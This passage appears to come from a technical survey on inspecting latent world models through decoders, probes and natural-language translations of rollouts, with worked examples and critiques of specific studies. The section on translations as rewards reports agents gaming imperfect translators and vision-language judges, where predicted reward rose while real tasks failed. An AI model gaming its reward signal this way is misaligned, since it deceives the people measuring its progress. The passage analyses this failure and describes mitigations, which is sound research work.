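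MuZero is a special case because its simulated latents can end up far from the encoded ones. Training the decoder jointly with the model over several simulated steps, as Guei and colleagues did, deals with this. If retraining the model isn't possible, one could fit a decoder after training to simulated latents, each paired with the real frame from the same step. A decoder trained this way may forecast the scene better, but it hides the errors that someone inspecting the rollout is looking for. For example, if the model always simulates a cup two centimeters short of where it really ends up, the decoder will learn to draw the cup two centimeters further on, and the picture will be correct while the plan rests on the wrong position.

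## Fitting probes for chosen quantities

A probe can give the distance in centimeters between a glass and the edge of the table, which a decoded image shows only roughly. Fitting one leaves the world model unchanged and takes seven steps:

1. Choose the quantity and decide how large an error is acceptable.
2. Collect episodes with the true value at every step.
3. Encode the start of each episode and roll the model forward with the episode's recorded actions.
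4. Save the simulated latent at each depth, along with the observed latent and the true value for the same moment.
5. Split the data by episode into training, validation and test sets.
6. Fit a linear probe, then a small nonlinear one.
7. Report R² on the test episodes, separately for each depth.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, carried out almost all of these steps for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. They also used probes to plan with LeWorldModel, scoring each plan by the physical state that a probe decoded from every simulated step. This earned more reward than the usual method of comparing the last latent with the goal's latent.

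### Choosing the quantity

The acceptable error depends on the use. An error of 1 centimeter may be fine for telling whether a glass is about to fall, while 5 centimeters is too much. R² doesn't show this directly, because it measures error relative to the spread of the true values. The conversion is

$$\text{typical error} = \text{standard deviation of the true values} \times \sqrt{1-R^2}$$

If the position of the glass has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters in the test data, an R² of 0.9 means a typical error of 3.2 centimeters. A typical error of 1 centimeter requires an R² of 0.99.

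How the quantity is expressed as a number also matters. Angles of 359° and 1° represent almost the same direction but are far apart as numbers, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted one probe for the sine and one for the cosine and computed the angle from both.

Estimating velocity takes more than one camera frame. LeWorldModel encodes each image separately, so these probes received three consecutive latents. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the model to work from one frame instead of three, the velocity error on a pole-balancing task rose from about 10% to 130% of the error of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. No probe could have recovered the velocity, because the single frame given to the model did not contain it.

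### Recording the episodes

For each task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, choosing actions at random with occasional bursts of strong movement to cover a wide range of positions and speeds. Recordings of an expert would cover a narrower range. If the glass never comes near the edge in the training episodes, the probe must extrapolate to latents for that situation. The episodes should also be absent from the world model's own training data, which it may encode unusually well.

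Replaying the recorded actions gives each simulated latent a label. Step 5 of the rollout and step 5 of the episode come after the same five actions from the same start, so the model should have predicted the true position at that step.

### Splitting and fitting

As with the decoder for Push-T, the split has to be by whole episodes, or near-copies of the test frames end up in the training set. The validation episodes serve to choose settings, such as the penalty in the linear probe:

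$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot z_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is a latent state, $y_i$ is the true value, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset to fit. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which helps when the latent has many dimensions and there are few episodes. This method is called ridge regression.

The nonlinear probe is a small neural network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used one with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The linear probe comes first because its success is easier to interpret. It means that the quantity increases steadily along one direction in latent space. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, as was nearly the case for the block's angle in LeWorldModel, the information is present but encoded in a more complicated way, and the probe may be doing some of the computation itself.

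### A worked example of R²

Suppose that in four test episodes the glass ends up 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimeters from the edge at step 5. A probe fitted on observed latents gives these readings:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Reading from the observed latent | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Reading from the simulated latent | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.53 |

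The formula is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the reading and $\bar y$ the average true value, here 2.5. The denominator is 5. The squared errors add up to 0.18 for the observed latents, so R² is 1 − 0.18/5 = 0.96. For the simulated latents they add up to 2.34, which gives 0.53.

The simulated readings shrink towards the mean, so the largest errors are at the extremes. The glass that is 1 centimeter from the edge appears to be 2 centimeters away, which makes the most dangerous of the four plans look safer than it is.

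Correlation wouldn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on scale. It is 0.98 for both rows of readings. In *LiND-JEPA*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on observed latents and applied them to rollouts of four models. The correlation with the true values fell with rollout depth in all four, but correlation doesn't measure how much of the error was shrinkage.

R² can also be far below zero. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a value of −6.14 for a collapsed version of LeWorldModel, so the mean squared error was about seven times the variance of the true values.

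Each depth needs its own score, because probe accuracy at depth 0 doesn't measure the quality of the dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this by adding noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator of the pole-balancing task while leaving the encoding unchanged. The probes still scored 1, but planning with the simulator earned less reward.

### Observed or simulated latents

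In the example, a probe fitted on simulated latents would probably score higher. If it used the same direction in latent space, it could stretch the readings by a factor of about three and center them on the true average of 2.5. The values 2.0, 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 would become 1.1, 1.7, 3.3 and 3.9, with an R² of 0.97. (Four points are too few for a real fit, but the same can happen with thousands.) Like a decoder fitted to simulated latents, the new probe forecasts better because it corrects the model's error, so its readings no longer match what the model represents. For example, it would read 1.1 centimeters when the plan may still be based on a distance of 2 centimeters.

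Applying the new probe to observed latents shows the effect of its correction, because those latents don't need it. The probe would give readings of −1.3, 0.8, 5.1 and 6.6, with an R² of −2.48, and would place the first glass off the table.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, ran this kind of cross-check with probes for the action that caused a transition. They fitted one probe on real transitions and one on predicted transitions, then tested each on both. Some of their models were trained with an extra loss that made actions easy to recover from predicted transitions. In Push-T, that loss reduced the probe's error on predicted transitions from 0.17 to 0.01. In several of these models, however, the probe that did well on predicted transitions did much worse on real ones. The dynamics model receives the action as an input, so its output can contain a trace of the action that is absent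 from the encoding of a real frame.

The opposite choice has a weakness too. A probe fitted on observed latents may misread a simulated latent that has drifted away from its training data, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider warn. A low score can then be the probe's fault. Fitting both probes and testing them on simulated latents narrows down the explanation:

| Probe fitted on observed latents | Probe fitted on simulated latents | Likely explanation |
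|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The rollout predicts the quantity correctly |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The rollout is wrong in a consistent way, or it stores the quantity differently from the encoder |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The rollout has lost the quantity, or the quantity was unpredictable |

Probes alone can't distinguish between two explanations of the middle case. The model may place the glass at 2 centimeters, or it may place it at 1 centimeter and store that distance on a different scale during rollouts. MuZero's simulated latents similarly ended up in another region.

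Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, fitted one probe per quantity on simulated latents from all five depths they tested. A shared probe can't learn a separate correction for each depth, so it hides less of the simulation's error than five separate probes would. Probe errors were lower at every depth for a model trained on its own rollouts than for one trained on single steps. Because each model had its own probes, this shows that the first model's rollouts kept more information about the physical state, but not necessarily that its simulated states were more accurate.

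Readouts trained on rollouts seem to handle drifted latents better. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, a decoder trained on rollouts had an error of 0.28 on latents that had drifted by 0.3, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary decoder. Its training also changed the world model, which may explain some of the improvement.

The main reading for inspecting a plan should come from the probe fitted on observed latents. Fitting on simulated latents makes more sense when the goal is a correct warning. *ContactGuard* (2026) describes a system that predicts, before a gripper closes, whether the grasp will fail. The system simulates to just after the planned closing and feeds the resulting latent to a linear probe, which returns the probability of failure. Because the robot needs to stop in time, it benefits from any correction the probe can make.

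### Controls

A probe may score highly because the task is easy or the probe is powerful, in which case the score is weak evidence about the world model. Four controls help rule this out.

Researchers can fit the same probe to the raw pixels of the camera images. If it does equally well, the quantity was already easy to read before the model processed the images.

An untrained network with random weights still passes on some information about its input, so only the improvement in probe performance over such a network is evidence of what training added.

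**Shuffled labels.** When the true values are shuffled so that they no longer match their latents, there is nothing to learn, and a sound probe should score about zero on test data. A clearly negative score means the probe is fitting noise. For ordinary linear regression with $n$ independent examples and $p$ inputs, the expected score is roughly $-p/(n-p)$, or −0.03 for 8,000 examples and 256 inputs. The library by Challagundla and colleagues includes a permutation test, which repeats the shuffling to measure how often chance matches the real score. The shuffled-label probe of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider takes the true state as input instead of the latents. This gives every model the same baseline, but it can't show whether a probe overfits the latents.

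**Limited probe size.** A large enough network could compute the position of the glass from almost any faithful encoding of the image. With a small probe, the model has to do more of that computation. Shen and colleagues also limited the input to their linear probe, giving it only the 24 directions, out of 192, in which their own model's latents varied most. A small object may hardly affect those directions, so the probe could miss it.

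Even a reading that passes all four controls may be irrelevant to the model's predictions. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) notes that a probe can extract a physical parameter that doesn't affect the model's forecasts. A good probe score also doesn't guarantee good plans. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* compares four versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T. Their probes all had an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

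### Othello-GPT

Much of this work goes back to Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. It learned to predict legal moves, with an error rate of 0.01% when trained on random games. The researchers then asked whether its internal vectors contained the board position.

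The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always predicting "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. In the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network but at least 25.4% of the time on the untrained one, so they could not have computed the board state on their own.

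*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so recovering a disc's color requires combining its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. When a linear probe fails, this result is a reason to try expressing the quantity in other ways before concluding that the model stores it in a complicated form.

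The later study also tested its probes on 1,000 held-out games. Li and colleagues had split individual positions at random, which could put neighboring positions from the same game in both the training and test sets.

### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND layer by layer

Othello-GPT predicts moves rather than images. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same approach to two world models that predict images, IRIS and DIAMOND, using the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. Its network shrinks the image in four stages to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. Extra connections carry details around the bottleneck.

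Zhang took the true positions from the game's memory and fitted probes to every layer, using 10,000 frames per game. The table gives R² for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. For the two models, it gives the R² of the best layer.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
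| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score show little about either model, because raw pixels give the same results. The results for the ball are informative. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere across the 64-pixel image, R² values of 0.85 and 0.91 would mean typical horizontal errors of about 7 and 5.5 pixels. The vertical error would be about 12 pixels, so estimates of the ball's height would be of little use.

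In IRIS, a linear probe reads the ball's horizontal position almost as well from the image encoder, where it scores 0.83, as from the transformer, where it scores between 0.84 and 0.85 throughout. Zhang suggests that the encoder computes where objects are and the transformer handles how they change. Probes on single frames can't test this explanation.

DIAMOND's scores vary much more. The first three stages score below zero, as low as −1.45. The score rises to 0.78 in the fourth stage and 0.81 at the bottleneck, then falls again. At one stage after the bottleneck, the linear probe scores −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91. Zhang concludes that both models represent the game approximately linearly, but for DIAMOND this holds mainly around the bottleneck. The early stages must still contain information about the ball despite their negative scores, since the later stages get their information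 from them.

In Pong, which has no bricks, all the probes did better on the ball. The linear and nonlinear scores were 0.97 and 0.995 for IRIS, and 0.98 and 0.99 for DIAMOND.

The controls are weaker than they look. Shuffled labels should give a score near zero, so a score of −0.5 suggests that the probes had too many inputs for the number of frames. A 64 × 64 color image has 12,288 numbers, and each probe had only 8,000 training frames. This may be why the pixel probe failed on the ball, which is visible in most frames. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would be a fairer comparison. The untrained model's score of −1.14 on a paddle is also suspicious, because a linear probe can read that paddle almost perfectly from the pixels. Either the random network destroyed that information or the probe overfitted.

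Zhang tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting on four-fifths of the frames and testing on the rest, but does not report keeping frames from the same episode together. If neighboring frames were split between the training and test sets, the scores for the ball are too high.

The biggest limitation for reading a rollout is that all of these probes have been scored only on real frames (depth 0). A probe that locates the ball accurately there may not do so at step 5 of a rollout. Testing this would require rolling IRIS forward with recorded actions and applying the same probes to its simulated states.

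### Pushing a state along the probe's direction

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information that the probes read. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in latent space along which the reading increases fastest. Zhang pushed the states in one of the transformer's middle layers along this direction,

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

and measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next tokens changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

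This is weak evidence, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A small push in almost any direction changes the predictions by an amount that grows with the square of the push's size. The correlation between evenly spaced numbers starting at zero and their squares is about 0.97, so a random direction could give the same result.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang takes to suggest that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But the push changes the probe's reading by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, and $\lVert w \rVert$ differs between probes, so the same $\alpha$ might change the paddle reading by 20 pixels and the ball reading by two. For comparison, replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1.

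Li and colleagues used a more specific test on Othello-GPT. They changed its internal vectors until the probe's output for one disc switched color, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. A similar test for IRIS would change the state until the probe's estimate of the ball's position shifted by, say, 10 pixels, decode the predicted frame, and check whether the ball had moved 10 pixels in the same direction. Changes of the same size to the state in random directions should not move the ball in the same way.

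## Translating rollouts into sentences

Someone comparing six plans of 64 steps each would have to look at 384 decoded images, or decide in advance which quantities to probe. A sentence such as "the arm moves left, hits the glass and lifts the cup" covers a whole plan and several objects, and readers don't need engineering knowledge to understand it. It is less precise, because it leaves out how hard the arm hits the glass and how far the glass moves.

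A useful description has to cover states as well as actions. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, give the example of a household robot that announces it will wipe the table. The owner can't tell from this whether the robot expects objects on the table, or what it will do with them.

### How Somniloquy works

Barker and Leonetti's system, Somniloquy (the word means talking in one's sleep), translates rollouts of DreamerV3 in four steps:

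1. Take 16 consecutive latent states, each consisting of the memory and the code.
2. Pass each one through the same linear layer, which converts it to a vector of the size that the translator uses.
3. Pass all 16 vectors through a transformer encoder, which relates the steps to each other.
4. Generate the sentence word by word with a transformer decoder, which uses the encoder's output and the words so far.

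The training sentences come from a narrator, a program with hand-written rules. While the agent explores, the system stores the simulator's true state alongside the camera images. The narrator turns 16 steps of true states into a sentence, and the translator learns to produce that sentence from the latents for the same steps. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{trans}} = -\sum_n \ln p(l_n \mid l_1,\dots,l_{n-1}, s_1,\dots,s_{16})$$

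where $l_n$ is the narrator's $n$th word and $s_1$ to $s_{16}$ are the latent states. After training, the system no longer needs the true state, so it could in principle run on a real robot.

The translator can output only words that the narrator uses. If the narrator's rules never mention glasses, no translation will mention them, even if a probe can locate a glass in the latent state. The narrator can also describe things the agent couldn't have observed, such as a cup inside a closed cupboard that the agent has never opened. The latent state can't contain information about that cup, so the translator learns to guess whatever the cupboard usually holds. The rules should therefore cover only what the agent could have observed.

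The translator trains on latents from real observations, but at planning time its input is simulated. As with probes, training on real latents keeps the translator from learning to correct the simulation's errors, but it may misread latents that have drifted.

### Letting the translation change the model

Barker and Leonetti trained the translator and the world model together, with the combined loss

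$$L = L_{\text{world}} + 10\,L_{\text{trans}}$$

The weight of 10 makes the translation loss about as large as the image reconstruction loss. In one version, the translation loss also trains the world model, which pushes the latents to include what the narrator mentions. In the other, its gradients are blocked from reaching the world model, so it trains only the translator.

Both versions translated about equally well and earned similar rewards in Crafter. The agent was also tested in AI2THOR, a realistic 3D house simulator, where it earned a reward for each new kitchen object it picked up. There it seemed to do better and more consistently when the translation loss could change the world model. Barker and Leonetti made this the default. Blocking the gradients is better for inspecting an existing model, as it is with an added decoder.

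### Scoring a translation

Suppose the arm carries out a three-step plan, and the narrator correctly describes what happened as "the arm moves left, hits the glass and lifts the cup". The translation of the rollout, produced before the arm moved, was "the arm moves left, passes the glass and lifts the cup".

Barker and Leonetti score translations with BLEU-4, which counts how many runs of one to four words also occur in the narrator's sentence:

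| Length of run | Runs in the translation | Runs that match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 11 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 2 words | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 3 words | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 words | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for translations that are too short, which doesn't apply here:

$$(0.91 \times 0.80 \times 0.67 \times 0.50)^{1/4} = 0.70$$

A perfect translation scores 1, so 0.70 is a high score for a sentence that misses the accident. An accurate rewording, "the gripper moves left, hits the glass and raises the cup", scores only 0.53. Somniloquy seldom rewords anything because its training sentences all follow the same rules, but the problem is serious for descriptions written by people. Wu and colleagues compared descriptions of a robot grasping a cup by the handle, grasping it by the rim, or failing to grasp it. ROUGE-L, another word-overlap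 measure, often failed to separate descriptions of the same outcome from descriptions of different ones, but similarity scores from a language model separated them well.

Scoring individual facts is more informative. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split the correct description into facts and give each one 1 if the translation supports it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it contradicts it. The example gets 1 for moving left, 0 for the glass and 1 for the cup. The average of 0.67 still looks acceptable, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for the most important facts, such as collisions.

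None of these scores shows whether an error comes from the rollout or the translation. The simulated arm may have missed the glass, in which case "passes" is a faithful translation. Barker and Leonetti list this ambiguity among their main limitations. As with decoded images, also translating the latents observed when the plan is executed can help locate the error. If that translation contains "hits", the error is probably in the rollout.

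In Barker and Leonetti's tests, translations in Crafter scored consistently high throughout training. Scores in AI2THOR were also good, but lower and more variable. Each Crafter run reused one map for every episode, so the scores don't show how well the translator would describe an unfamiliar map. Barker and Leonetti also compare only the two versions of Somniloquy, so it's unclear how well a translator could score by repeating common phrases.

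### Probabilities from many sentences

If the environment is random, a correct translation can differ from what happens next. Barker and Leonetti tested this case in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with teleporters that send the agent to one of several fixed places. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and compared the share of sentences naming each destination to the true probability of being sent there.

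Suppose a teleporter has three equally likely destinations, and the 30 sentences name them 14, 9 and 7 times. The researchers' measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.467-0.333| + |0.300-0.333| + |0.233-0.333|\right) = 0.13$$

Zero would be a perfect match, but even a perfect model and translator would average about 0.10 with only 30 samples. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations capture the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". They could not tell how much of the remaining error came from the world model and how much from the translator.

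### Choosing between plans by their descriptions

Wu and colleagues started from an already trained world model instead. Their system, FOREWARN, feeds the latents of a frozen DreamerV3 into Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters. It keeps 16 of the 64 simulated latents, because neighboring steps are nearly the same, and a linear layer converts each one into the form Llama normally receives from its image encoder. They trained this layer and a small set of weights added to Llama on descriptions they wrote by hand. The tuned Llama describes each of the six candidate plans, then picks the one whose description best fits the instruction.

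The table shows how often the descriptions matched what really happened in two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips:

| Model | Input | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | Latents of the real future | 92% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Simulated latents (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Current images, with the actions as text | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Images of the real future | 61% | 43% |
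| GPT-4o | Images decoded from the rollout | 36% | 33% |

The results for GPT-4o don't show that latents are a better input than images. GPT-4o had no training on these descriptions, and it made many mistakes even with real images.

The version of Llama without simulated latents is a useful control, because a language model can often produce a plausible description without them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports this problem in systems that translate the internal vectors of language models. On a common test, the best such system answered 64% of questions correctly for Llama 3, and so did Llama 3 when it received only the original text. FOREWARN's large lead over its control suggests that its descriptions depend on the rollout, but the control had to read the actions as text, which language models do badly. A stricter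 test would give FOREWARN the latents of a different plan and check whether its description changes to match.

FOREWARN trains its translator on simulated latents paired with descriptions of what really happened, so the translator can learn to correct the world model's errors, as a probe fitted on simulated latents can. In a small test on the cup task, the descriptions were right 90% of the time and the world model's predictions were right 80% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the translator correcting errors.

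The descriptions were most useful when the instruction changed. The first cup instruction was to serve water to a guest, which made the handle the right place to grasp. The new one warned that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to use the rim. Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN with a classifier that predicts success directly from the simulated latents. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, including a third task, putting a fork into a bowl:

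| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

When the instruction changed, the classifier kept choosing the outcomes it had learned were right for the old one. FOREWARN's descriptions of the grasp stayed valid, and only the judgment of which grasp was better had to change. Each decision took 3.7 seconds, with only 0.1 seconds spent on the simulation. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the world model's predictions.

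### Fluent sentences and uncertainty

FOREWARN describes only the most likely future of each plan, so its sentences don't show how likely that future is. For example, "The robot grasps the cup by the handle" reads the same whether the model gives that outcome a probability of 55% or 99%. Translating several random rollouts of the same plan, as Somniloquy does, would show the difference.

The choice between descriptions can also be overconfident. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports results for FOREWARN on a task where a robot moves a cup to one of two bins. FOREWARN raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instruction named the bin, but by only 15 when the instruction was ambiguous. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's system lets the robot ask for clarification. It adds "none of the above" to the descriptions and has a language model give each option a probability.

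To decide which options are plausible, the researchers labeled the correct ones in 80 test cases and recorded the lowest probability given to any correct option in each case. They set a threshold that 69 of the 80 cases met, which guarantees that the correct options pass it in at least 85% of similar new cases. If only one plan passes, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the user a question, and if only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by another 15 points. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions are accurate, so it covers uncertainty about which plan the user wants but not errors in the rollout or its description.

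### Asking about the future

A general description of a rollout may leave out what the reader wants to know. *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the future. The model takes the current image, a sequence of planned actions and a question such as "Is the red moon touching the blue cube?" Asking the same question after one action, after two, and so on gives an answer and its probability for each step of the plan.

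A program wrote the training questions and answers from the simulator's true state, much like Somniloquy's narrator. On new episodes, the model answered 92.9% of questions correctly in a block-pushing simulator and 96.9% in another with a robot arm. Accuracy fell to about 88% in both when the blocks or the background had unfamiliar colors. Berg and colleagues also improved plans by adjusting the actions to raise the probabilities of the desired answers. The average success rate rose from 14.4% to 81.6% in the first simulator and from 45.3% to 76% in the second.

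Outside a simulator, the training answers have to come from another source. Berg and colleagues had large vision-language models label the images, and 87–92% of the labels were correct. About one training answer in ten would then be wrong, and a system trained on them could repeat any consistent mistakes.

This model's answers are its predictions, so there is no separate rollout to translate. The same is true of the model in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), which writes its simulated trajectory directly as text, alternating between actions and changes in the world. Anyone can read such a rollout, but the text may omit an object, such as a glass, that a latent state would have included.

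Pappa and colleagues also skip the simulation. Their system, DILLO, predicts a description of the outcome from the planned actions and the latent state of the policy that proposed them. It takes 0.26 seconds, about a fourteenth of FOREWARN's time, and raised success by up to 15 percentage points. But it produces no intermediate states to check the description against. They argue that the policy's latent state contains all the information needed to predict the outcome, but their results only partly support this. They compared the directions of movement in the descriptions with the simulator's record. A similar-sized model given an image of the real outcome scored higher than the larger version of DILLO in seven of eight sets of tasks. People rated DILLO's descriptions 3.62 out of 5, although a description can match what people expect without matching the latent state.

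### Translations as rewards

Barker and Leonetti also used translations to train agents. A person writes a goal, such as "go to the red key", and the agent practices inside the world model without needing rewards from the environment. It gets a reward of 1 at the first step where the translation of the rollout so far contains the goal's words, and 0 at every other step.

Somniloquy trained its world model on 50,000 random steps in BabyAI, a grid world with colored objects, then froze it and trained a separate agent for each of four goals. For comparison, it also trained agents with a reward predictor that had learned from the true rewards, and others that received the translation reward only at the end of each rollout. After 100 training updates, all the agents reached their goals in every test in the real environment. Inside the simulation, Somniloquy's reward worked about as well as the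 predictor, while rewarding only the last step slowed learning. The test was easy, with one fixed environment and a narrator designed around this kind of goal.

In harder settings, this reward encourages the agent to find states that the translator gets wrong. Suppose the translator falsely reports success in one of every 100 failed rollouts. A person who reads ten translations probably won't see this mistake. But an agent that fails 10,000 rollouts during training could be rewarded for about 100 of them, and training would reinforce whatever behavior produced them. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent similarly exploited flaws in its world model, and a translator adds more flaws to exploit.

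*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports such a failure with a vision-language model that judged success in a simulated assembly task. The model often marked the task as successful too early. The agent's predicted reward went up during training, but the agent never completed the task.

A stricter judge reduces the problem. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as successful only if a vision-language model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which produced far fewer false successes than accepting any "yes". An agent can still learn to reach states that the judge confidently misclassifies, so it helps to run the agent in the real environment at intervals during training, as Barker and Leonetti did, and to stop if the simulated success rate rises while the real one does not.

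## Measuring how readings worsen with rollout depth

Comparing images decoded from the observed and simulated latents shows roughly whether an error comes from the readout or the rollout. Comparing a probe's readings of the same latents shows how much of the error comes from each.

### Locating an error

Suppose a world model simulates a cart with a pole hinged on top. At rollout depth 10, the true angle of the pole is 12.0°, but a probe reads 7.0° from the simulated latent. Encoding the real camera frame from the same moment and applying the same probe gives 11.5°. The total error then splits into two parts:

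$$\underbrace{12.0 - 7.0}_{\text{total: } 5.0} = \underbrace{12.0 - 11.5}_{\text{readout: } 0.5} + \underbrace{11.5 - 7.0}_{\text{rollout: } 4.5}$$

The readout accounts for 0.5° of the error, including anything the encoder lost, because that much remains even when the latent comes from the real frame. The other 4.5° appears only with the simulated latent, so it comes from the rollout, and a better probe would improve this reading only slightly.

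The split has to be repeated over many episodes, where positive and negative errors can cancel. If the probe reads 1° too high in half of the episodes and 1° too low in the rest, the average error is zero. Squaring the errors before averaging prevents this, but the squared parts don't generally add up to the squared total. In the example, the squared total is 25, while the readout's part is 0.25 and the rollout's part is 20.25. The remaining 4.5 is twice the product of the two errors.

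Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, subtract the readout's squared error from the total and attribute the whole difference to the dynamics model. They applied this method to LeWorldModel's predictions one step ahead, using a probe fitted only on real observations as the readout. For a robot arm moving a cube, the method attributed 0.3% of the error to the dynamics model, even though the model's predictions were worse than assuming that everything keeps moving at its current velocity. The probe's own error was so large that it hid the model's. When nearly all of the error comes from the readout, the readout needs to be improved before anyone can judge the rollout.

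The 4.5° can also include readout error, because a probe may misread a simulated latent that has drifted. If the latent represents an angle of 9.0° and the probe reads it as 7.0°, 2.0° of the 4.5° comes from readout error.

Cheung and He checked for this problem by measuring the distance between simulated and observed latents without a probe. Across 15 checkpoints of the model in Push-T, this distance had a correlation of 0.85 with the error measured by the probe, so the probe's averages seem trustworthy. For individual predictions the correlation was only 0.01, so the distance can't confirm that a particular reading of 7.0° is wrong by 4.5°.

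### Two conditions for a faithful model

The pole's angle is only one quantity in one task, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it means for a whole latent world model to be right. They call such a model faithful. Their definition uses an encoder $E$, which may use the whole history of observations, and a dynamics model $F$, and it has two conditions.

**Dynamics equivariance.** Predicting the next latent gives the same result as waiting for the real next observation and encoding it:

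$$F(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

**State sufficiency.** Two situations have the same latent only if their true states $s$ are the same:

$$z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}$$

Both conditions apply only after the model has received a certain number of observations, since a single frame can't show how fast the pole is falling.

If the first condition holds exactly, it holds at every depth, because each simulated latent equals the observed one, so the next prediction starts from the correct latent. The second condition makes it possible in principle to recover any physical quantity from the latent, though not necessarily with a small probe.

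Under this demanding standard, a model is unfaithful if it gives the same latent to an upright glass and a fallen one, even if its robot only has to move a cup and does so perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose a definition that does not depend on the task, so that a faithful model could serve for any task in the same environment. That is the right standard for checking a plan for accidents, because accidents usually involve something outside the task.

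### Latent rollout consistency

To measure violations of the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of each test episode, roll the model forward with the recorded actions, and compare the simulated latent $\hat z$ at depth $k$ with the observed latent $z$ at the same step. Over all episodes $e$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LRC}(k) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,k} - \hat z_{e,k} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,k} - \bar z_k \rVert^2}$$

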